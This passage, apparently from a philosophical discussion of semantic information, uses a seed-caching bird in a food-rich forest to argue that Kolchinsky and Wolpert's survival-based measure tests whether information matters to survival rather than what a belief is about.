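In the forest with plenty of wild food, the largest R leaves the bird with no belief about its cache. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure gives a similar result, since the bird survives just as well after someone scrambles its memory. These results are sensible as a test of whether the cache's location matters to the bird's survival. They are less convincing as an account of content, because a bird that remembers hiding its seeds under the oak would still look under the wrong tree if they were under the beech, even if it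 didn't need them.
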